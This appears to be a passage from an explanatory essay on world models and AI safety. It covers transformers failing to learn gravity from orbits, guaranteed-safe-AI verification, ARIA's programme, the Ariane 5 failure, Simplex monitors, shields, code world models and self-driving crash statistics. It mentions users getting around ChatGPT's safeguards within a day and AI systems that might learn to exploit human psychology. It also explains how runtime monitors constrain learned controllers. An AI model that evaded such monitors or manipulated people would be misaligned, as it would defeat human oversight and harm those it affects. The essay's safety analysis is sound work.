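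They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. The data came to 20 billion tokens, the small units in which a transformer receives its input. A transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers learned from this data to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the real positions (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

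For the inductive bias probe, the state was the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The new tasks used numbers calculated from this state instead of 0s and 1s. The researchers compared the transformer with a simple learner that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

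They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. First they retrained the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Then they retrained it on force magnitudes in thousands of simulated systems. They divided its predictions into five samples and ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on each one.

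| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Under the second formula, doubling a planet's distance from its sun would leave the force unchanged, when it should fall to a quarter.

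As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the test was fair for a learner that already had the right state. The transformer's task was harder because it had to infer the masses from the motion. Symbolic regression also returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. The five results therefore show that the transformer's predictions followed no consistent law of gravitation, but they don't show that the network contained five laws of its own.

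### A different setup, a different model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each bin. Nothing in the symbols indicated which bins were close together, so the network had to learn this from the data.

The network learned only roughly which positions its symbols represent. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the true coordinates from the symbols, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distance this inaccurately has little chance of learning a law that depends on it.

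In smaller experiments with a point moving back and forth on a line, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. The problem disappears if the network receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins, because small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tested.

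The network still did not learn Newton's law when it received up to 100 past positions. Simple probes could recover the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but they recovered the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. When Liu and colleagues let it use only the last two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. They chose two positions because, in Newton's theory, a planet's present position and velocity determine its next position, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both.

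This works only because their experiment was simpler than the original, with every planet orbiting a sun of the same mass. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the largest suns were ten times as heavy as the smallest. A network limited to two positions couldn't work out the sun's mass, because two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun attracts it. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes. They didn't retrain their network on a few forces to see whether it predicted others correctly, which is the test that the first network failed.

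### Who supplies the constraint

The reply weakens the sceptics' case by showing that an ordinary transformer, given continuous coordinates and enough past positions, learned a compact description of an orbit rather than a set of unrelated rules. This description ranks as at least an orrery on Andreas's scale. The original failure therefore does not prove that transformers can learn only unrelated rules.

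In other ways, the reply supports the sceptics. The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions than the force-based one, because using a long record makes it less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards accurate prediction would therefore favour the ellipse-fitting network. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based kind would still predict well in situations far outside the training data. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, for example, the force-based network would need only two observations after the collision to predict the planet's path. The ellipse-fitting network would be fitting one ellipse to positions from two orbits, most of them from the old one.

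People also supplied the constraint that led to the force. Liu and colleagues describe it as a minimal assumption, that the future depends on the recent past, and it does assume much less than the law of gravitation. But they knew to use two positions because they already had Newton's theory. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had recovered the law of gravitation earlier, with more help, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a simulator on orbits and applied symbolic regression to what it had learned, but as Vafa and colleagues point out, the simulator's design already included Newton's laws of motion.

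Mitchell had suggested why such limits might help. People probably use heuristics too, but they have little working memory and limited energy, and their surroundings keep changing. Mitchell guesses that these conditions force people to form more abstract models, and that machines may need similar limits. The experiment with two positions fits this idea well, because a shorter memory produced the more general model. It also shows why the idea would be hard to apply in a field where nobody has yet found the laws. Engineers would have to search for the right limit, and predictive accuracy on familiar data could lead them to the wrong one.

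## The case that dangerous uses need a model people can read and check

Liu and colleagues could steer a network towards the force of gravity because they already knew Newton's theory. Dalrymple and colleagues would use such knowledge more directly. Where mistakes could be disastrous, they want a separate world model that experts can read and check, and a proof that the AI system is safe according to that model. They call this family of methods *guaranteed safe AI*.

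Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with the early history of bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials presumably helped too, but an engineer who can calculate how much load a bridge will bear doesn't have to find its limit by testing it with heavier and heavier loads.

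### World model, specification and verifier

In this framework, the *world model* takes the present state and a possible action and returns what could happen next. It works like a transition function, except that it may return a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose the designers of the can-collecting robot know from long records that the charge drops in 10% of searches. For a new type of battery, they may know only that the figure is between 5% and 20%, with no reason to think any value in that range more likely than another. Specialists call this Knightian uncertainty, and the model has to include the whole range.

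The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Formally, it takes the AI system's policy and the world model and returns a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the robot never blocks a fire exit. The *verifier* takes the same two inputs and computes that number or proves a limit on it. If the result falls within a permitted range, the system has its guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide through collective deliberation how much risk to permit.

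Without a world model, a verifier could still check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a car's computer never commands full braking and full acceleration at the same time. It could not check whether the outputs would lead to anyone getting hurt, because that depends on what happens in the world afterward.

People have to understand the world model and the specification, because the proof does not establish that either is correct. They don't have to understand how the AI system works, or read the proof, which a program of a few hundred lines can check.

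### A valid proof on an icy road

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its computer takes 0.5 s to react to an obstacle, and its brakes then slow it by 6 m/s². These figures and the laws of motion make up the world model. The specification is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

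The car covers 10 m before the brakes act and about 33 m while braking, so it stops in about 43 m. A verifier can therefore prove that the car is safe if it detects every obstacle from at least 44 m away.

On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 m/s². The car would then need 100 m to brake and 110 m in total to stop. The proof for 43 m is still valid, but it is useless on this road. A car that detected an obstacle 44 m ahead would hit it at nearly 60 km/h.

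Dalrymple and colleagues address this problem in their definition. They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to *over-approximate* what could happen. An over-approximation includes every real possibility, even if it also includes some that could never occur. For the car, the model could give the braking rate only as a range from 2 to 8 m/s². The proof then has to hold for the worst value, 2 m/s², so the car needs 110 m, and the guarantee covers both ice and dry asphalt.

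This makes the car very cautious. On a dry road, it would leave more than twice the distance it needs. If it could see only 44 m ahead, it would have to slow down to about 12 m/s. The engineers also have to exclude complete brake failure from the range, because no distance would be long enough to allow for it. The proof therefore assumes that the brakes never fail completely.

### How strong a guarantee can be

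Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if engineers built it successfully:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's construction |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
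| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A network with only an implicit model is at level 0, and the learned game simulator in Ha and Schmidhuber's program is at level 1. Level 5 suits narrow claims that don't depend on the surroundings, such as that a program always sorts a list alphabetically. One system can combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a weaker one of other drivers.

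Verifiers are rated on a scale from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of increasingly thorough tests. At level 6, an automated search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but it can't be relied on to do so in a practical amount of time. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered at any given time. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

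Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, says in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that its supporters believe proofs can bring failure rates to effectively 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist who supports the approach, replied that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so a guarantee might be that a certain accident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. This claim is more modest, but it still depends on having the right world model.

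### Whether people can write down enough of the world

Dickson's main objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even if they did, engineers would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues agree about the data, noting that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

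Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects dangerous sequences, using a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about biology would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a narrower goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that it cannot make the sequences on a fixed list would need hardly any biology, but would offer no protection against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

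One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poorly understood environment leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty that the designers know about, like the range of braking rates, but not for possibilities that nobody considered.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could only be a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would require the world to be predictable enough to model. But the system might succeed by using an implicit model that nobody can read, or by correcting its course as it goes, as Brooks's robots did, so its success would not prove that people could write an equally good model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a more accurate model may sometimes be harder for people to understand.

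A better argument is that a model of the world can be much simpler than the skill of acting in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has written down how to play like a grandmaster. Writing a readable world model may therefore be easier than making a capable network's behaviour readable. Chess is a favourable case, though, because people invented its rules. Dalrymple and colleagues say only experience will show which task is easier in a given field.

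### People as part of the environment

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose to over-approximate people too. The model specifies a set of actions a person might take, without predicting which one they will choose, and the proof has to hold for every action in the set.

For a pedestrian, the set might be every movement at up to 2 m/s. Someone standing two metres from the car's path could step into it within a second, while the car in the example needs almost four seconds to stop, so no proof could cover a car driving at 20 m/s beside a busy pavement. The engineers could make the car slow down whenever it passes people, or they could exclude some behaviour, such as stepping out without looking, which would make the proof depend on an assumption about psychology.

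Setting such limits is even harder when the danger comes from what an AI system tells people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology for systems that might learn to exploit it. If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, hardly any message can be proved safe. Choosing a smaller set of reactions would require a reliable theory of how people respond to persuasion. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that models of social behaviour cannot be as rigorous as models of sensors.

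The specification raises similar problems, because someone has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as a starting point that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Whether an event counts as harmful can therefore depend on the chosen default. For example, a doctor who withholds a drug harms the patient if the default is treatment, but not if the default is no treatment.

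Safety is sometimes easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. The requirement that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian is easy to write down, even though nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels show one. A proof that the car meets this requirement then needs an assumption about how reliably its cameras detect people, which engineers can at least test.

### From power grids to software

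*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, lists world models with formal guarantees among the approaches worth pursuing. It describes formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, as providing a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. It also says that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

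The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has run a programme to develop the approach since 2024. It has £59 million in backing, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs.

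The plan has changed considerably. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that project went towards tools for writing models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

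ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems where software controls physical equipment or operations. It is instead spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some earlier projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But the changes move the work to software, where written models are much closer to complete because the rules of a programming language largely determine what a program will do. Ammann cites a successful precedent in HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. The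 proofs took a great deal of work, especially for larger systems, and ARIA hopes that AI will reduce that work.

Even in software, the world model can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs covered the programs but not the hardware that ran them.

### Whether a proof only moves the risk

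As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A critic could say that the proof has then only moved the risk from the AI system to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues provide a simple way to calculate how much risk remains. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

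(1 − ε)ⁿ

A perfect proof of safety adds very little if the model it relies on is unreliable. Suppose a car's world model makes ten predictions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The probability of a safe hour is then at least 96.5%. To guarantee the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion hours by this calculation, the chance of error per prediction would have to be below about three in 100 trillion. This is a worst-case calculation because it treats every model error as an accident. Over-approximation can also make errors less likely.

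Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is a strong argument for written models, but it depends on someone comparing the beliefs with the facts.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute after launch. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software in the inertial reference system, which calculates a rocket's orientation and movement. The software had worked well on Ariane 4. People had written all of it and had reasoned about the conditions it would face, although it was not a complete world model and nobody had proved it safe.

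The program converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number always stayed within this limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large about 30 seconds after lift-off. The unit's computer registered an error and shut down, as its specification required. The main computer then processed the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

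The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they had a target for the computer's workload and believed that these values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. That depended on the rocket's trajectory, but the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds because of a requirement from earlier rockets, which could restart a late countdown more quickly that way.

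The rocket's backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the usual argument for backups, which is that if two components each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together at most once in a million. The two units on Ariane 5 ran identical software on the same flight, so their failures were not independent. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a spare unit can cover, but not for a design mistake.

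### Assumptions that people can list

The Inquiry Board concluded that every critical device should come with a declaration of its limitations. For the inertial reference system, this would have included the largest horizontal velocity the software could handle. Anyone comparing that figure with the planned trajectory would have seen the problem. The Board also recommended reviewing all the flight software to identify its implicit assumptions and check them against the equipment's limits.

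The written code also made the failure easy to diagnose. Within about five weeks of starting work, the Board had traced it to one unprotected conversion and explained why the engineers had left it unprotected. Simulations with data from the flight reproduced the chain of events.

The skin-lesion network that relied on rulers failed differently. Nobody had decided that rulers should count as evidence of cancer, so the designers had no such assumption to declare or review. Researchers can recover some of a network's rules, as they did with OthelloGPT, but they can't yet list all the conditions in which those rules work. Engineers can watch for unusual inputs, but they may not know which unusual features matter.

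A written model lets its users monitor specific assumptions. If a proof requires braking of at least 6 m/s², a runtime monitor could measure the car's deceleration whenever it brakes and slow the car down if the figure drops. The warning has to come early, because a car that first detects ice while braking for an obstacle 44 m ahead can no longer stop in time. The proof's guarantee applies only while the model fits the world, and the monitor checks whether it still does. This answers a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

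Omissions are harder to list. The stopping-distance formula has a term for braking, so a reviewer can ask whether 6 m/s² is realistic. But it leaves out the slope of the road, which a reviewer would have to think of unprompted. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity would reduce the car's deceleration to about 5 m/s², and the car would need about 50 m to stop.

A monitor could still detect this error by comparing the car's predicted speed with its real speed, even if nobody had thought of slopes. Ammann's plan includes general checks of this kind, in which software compares incoming observations with the mathematical model. Engineers could check a separate learned model the same way, because it also makes predictions, but a network that outputs only actions gives them no predictions to compare with events.

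## The case for combining learned and written models

Engineers can let a network control a car or an aircraft and use a written model for the smaller task of predicting when the network's next action would be dangerous. They can also compress a learned model into a form that a verifier can handle, or have a language model write the world model as a program. Supporters of these combinations accept that networks deal with messy inputs better than written rules do, but they want the parts that people have to trust to be small enough to check.

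### A simple controller beside a complex one

The best-known runtime monitor is the *Simplex architecture*, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. His paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one first, through an interface that lets it reorder the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the final list is always correct, however many bugs the fast program has.

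A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha instead uses a written model to predict the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the system stable from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The complex controller may perform badly in many other ways, but it cannot put the system in a state the simple controller can't recover from.

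Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, and a backup uses control laws from the older Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle. A backup can be even simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which stops military aircraft from flying into the ground by using a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

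The proof for this design does not depend on the complex controller, so engineers can replace that controller with a neural network, and retrain the network every week, without redoing the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for this reason, since complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is not yet feasible.

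A provably safe backup can be difficult to build. An aircraft can usually climb away from danger, but a car that brakes to a stop in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need for a proven backup. At each step, an unverified backup controller proposes a series of commands that should bring the system to safety after the main controller's next action. The monitor checks the whole series against its model. If the series is safe, the monitor allows the action and stores the series. If not, it carries out the series it stored one step earlier, which has already passed the check. The system can then stay safe even if both controllers are wrong, but the monitor has to do much more computing at run time, and safety depends on the accuracy of its model.

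### How a shield finds the safe actions

*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield can either replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it or give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute a shield for a drone that delivers packages among buildings.

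The written model is a grid of cells in which wind may push the drone off course. The algorithm first marks the cells with buildings as unsafe. It then marks every cell from which the wind could force the drone into an unsafe cell, whatever the drone does. For example, a drone in a cell beside a building can fly north or east, but the wind could carry it into the building either way, so the algorithm marks that cell too. It repeats this step until there are no more cells to mark. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the drone in the unmarked cells.

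In one experiment, a second drone shared the grid, and the researchers assumed it was always trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never crashed, even while learning. It also learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed, because it didn't have to learn to avoid collisions.

In another experiment, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between them, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone flew. Drones with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than those with no shield or a zero-risk shield.

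A risk limit of this kind can be misleading, however. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system that makes four choices in a row, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The limit for the whole sequence is also 10%. Their kind of shield allows the risky action at the first step because the system could choose the safe action at every step after that. It allows the risky action at each later step for the same reason. A system that takes the risky action every time therefore has a 34% chance of disaster, even though the shield allowed each action. Stricter shields can prevent this, but they are harder to compute and tend to be overcautious.

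Shields also need a finite model of the environment. The best methods can handle billions of states, which is still too few for many real applications. Leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, makes the model much smaller. But if the designers leave out a feature that does affect safety, the shield gives no protection against the dangers it creates.

### Compressing a learned model into one that a verifier can check

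In many fields, nobody has a written model to build a shield from. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) starts from a trained network instead. One of its test problems is CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Each can take any value in a range, so there are too many states for a verifier to check one by one.

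The method first trains a network to balance the pole. A second network then sorts every possible state into one of 512 groups, each with a code of nine binary digits. Some of the digits record safety facts, such as whether the pole has tilted too far, so safe and unsafe states can never share a group. The method also learns how likely each group is to lead to each other group, and it learns a simplified controller that chooses actions based only on the current group. A standard algorithm can then compute how likely this controller is to fail in the compressed model. For CartPole, this probability was about 3%, with later failures counting for less than earlier ones.

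That figure describes the model, not the real cart and pole. To connect the two, the researchers measure the average mismatch between them in rewards, L_R, and in transitions, L_P. On average over the states the controller usually visits, the compressed model misjudges the controller's results by at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

The weight of each step relative to the one before, γ, was 0.99 in these experiments. For CartPole, L_R was at most 0.005 and L_P at most 0.40, so the formula gives a limit of about 40. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so this limit guarantees nothing about the 3%. Across the five test problems, the limit ranged from 15 to 68. To guarantee a probability to within 0.05, the transition mismatch would have to be at most about 0.0005, even with no error in the rewards.

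The real error may be far smaller than the limit, since the simplified controllers performed about as well as the original networks in the real environments. But that evidence comes from testing, which the method was supposed to improve on. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) points out that engineers' older simplified models, for systems that obey linear equations, came with a limit on how wrong a given prediction could be. There is still no accepted way to provide such a limit for a neural model.

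A low average error can also hide important errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. Because the robot almost never visited the shortcut, this mistake hardly affects the average. Delgrange proposes measuring the error separately for different parts of the environment, continuing to update it, and treating the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. This is a research plan, not a working system, but measuring error by area is the right aim, because a robot that finds a better route will leave the area where its model was accurate.

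### World models written as programs

A language model can write a world model as a computer program, which people can read and run. Wong and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2023, in which the language model translates a description into a structured model that does the reasoning. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that such a program always gives the same output for the same input, so its results are reproducible and can be formally verified. A language model that predicts each next state directly doesn't have this advantage.

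Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind on ten games, four of them invented for the study. For each game, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, the rules in plain English and records of five matches. They asked it to write a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the state after each move and detects the end of the game. They tested the program against every recorded move, and when it failed a test, they sent the error message back to Gemini for another attempt. A conventional search algorithm then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations before each one.

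For the five games without hidden information, including backgammon and a variant of chess, the programs were correct. The other five games were harder, even though the records included the hidden cards. The researchers checked these programs on 10,000 moves from new games:

| Game | Score on the original tests | Score on new games | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 100% | 6 |
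| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues attribute the poor result for gin rummy to the game's multi-stage scoring. They also had their system play against Gemini, which chose its own moves. The system beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information and beat or tied it in four of the other five. Its success at gin rummy is weak evidence of the program's quality, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to produce a valid move.

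The programs for Leduc poker, bargaining and hand of war passed every original test but still made mistakes in new games. In a harder version of the experiment, the records never included the hidden information, so the system had to infer a sequence of hidden events that would explain what a player had seen. For bargaining, the system passed all the original tests but only 67% of the new ones. A program that a language model writes from a few examples is therefore no more certain to be sound than a network trained on the same examples. The program's advantage is that a person who knows the rules can find and correct the faulty line, and the correction applies to every game. Language models have become much better at programming since this study, so they may now handle gin rummy, but passing a finite set of tests still does not prove that a program is correct.

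In *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026), programs of this kind led to successful plans for physical tasks 69% of the time on average, 23.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method that used code. They were nearly as useful as the true simulator for navigation and grasping but less so for pushing objects, where the result depends on the details of contact. Checking a few promising plans in the true simulator closed most of the gap, but a robot in a real kitchen has no such simulator.

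Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, recommends pairing language models with an independent checker. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google system that writes mathematical proofs and keeps trying until a proof checker accepts one. This works because the checker contains the full rules of proof, whereas someone would first have to supply the rules for a warehouse or a road.

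### Three ways to build a self-driving car

In an *end-to-end* design, one network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla describes its driving software this way. Engineers don't have to decide in advance which features of a scene matter, so the network can respond to a police officer's gesture or a ball rolling out between parked cars if the training data contained enough similar cases. Any world model inside the network is implicit. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, there may be no separate part that caused the fault. Engineers can add examples and retrain the network, but this may change its behaviour in other situations, so they have to test it all again.

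In a *modular* design, perception networks produce a readable list of the nearby road users, with their positions and speeds, as well as the lanes and traffic lights. A planner, which may itself be learned, works from that list. After an accident, investigators can compare the list with the recordings. If a cyclist is missing from the list, perception failed, and if the cyclist is there but the car drove on, the planner failed. The weakness is that the planner gets only what the list can express, which may not include, for example, the direction in which a pedestrian is looking.

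One system can use more than one of these designs. In late 2025, Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, described a system whose learned parts exchange both unreadable internal features and readable descriptions of objects and roads. A separate layer checks the path the system proposes.

Engineers can add a *rule layer* to either design. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, published the best-known one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017. It turns rules of careful driving into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

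d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the following car and u that of the car in front. The follower may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The leader may brake as hard as B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The follower then needs up to 47 m to stop and the leader needs at least 25 m, so the gap must be at least 22 m. If it gets any smaller, the rule layer makes the car brake, whatever the planner intended.

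RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes a crash, provided that other drivers stay within assumed limits, such as the hardest braking of B. This is much easier to prove than that the car will never be in a crash, because no driver can prevent every collision that someone else might cause.

| Design | Coverage | Finding faults | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Anything the sensors record and the training data teach | Hard, with no readable step between sensors and action | Large amounts of data, and retesting after every change |
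| Modular | Only what the readable account can express | Easier, because investigators can check each part | Labelled data, and engineering work to connect the parts |
| Added rule layer | Only the hazards in the rules | Easy for broken rules, but not for errors in the inputs | Larger gaps, unnecessary braking and often extra sensors |

### What crash records can show about the designs

Waymo has published the most detailed safety figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Three of Waymo's crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. The difference was largest at intersections,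 where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. It was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

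The comparison has weaknesses. Many human crashes go unreported, so Waymo must estimate how many to add, and its human figures leave out freeways. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human drives an older car with fewer sensors, so part of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so we would expect only three or four in 271 million miles. Still, these problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 3 serious crashes against 58.

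The figures cannot show which design is safest, because they measure a whole service, including its sensors, its maps and the company's choice of streets. There are no equally detailed figures for driverless Tesla or Mobileye cars on comparable roads, and Infobae cites specialists who say that the lack of common standards makes it hard to compare companies. If Tesla's cars crashed more often than Waymo's, the cause could be the end-to-end design or Tesla's reliance on cameras.

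### When the monitor and the network share their perception

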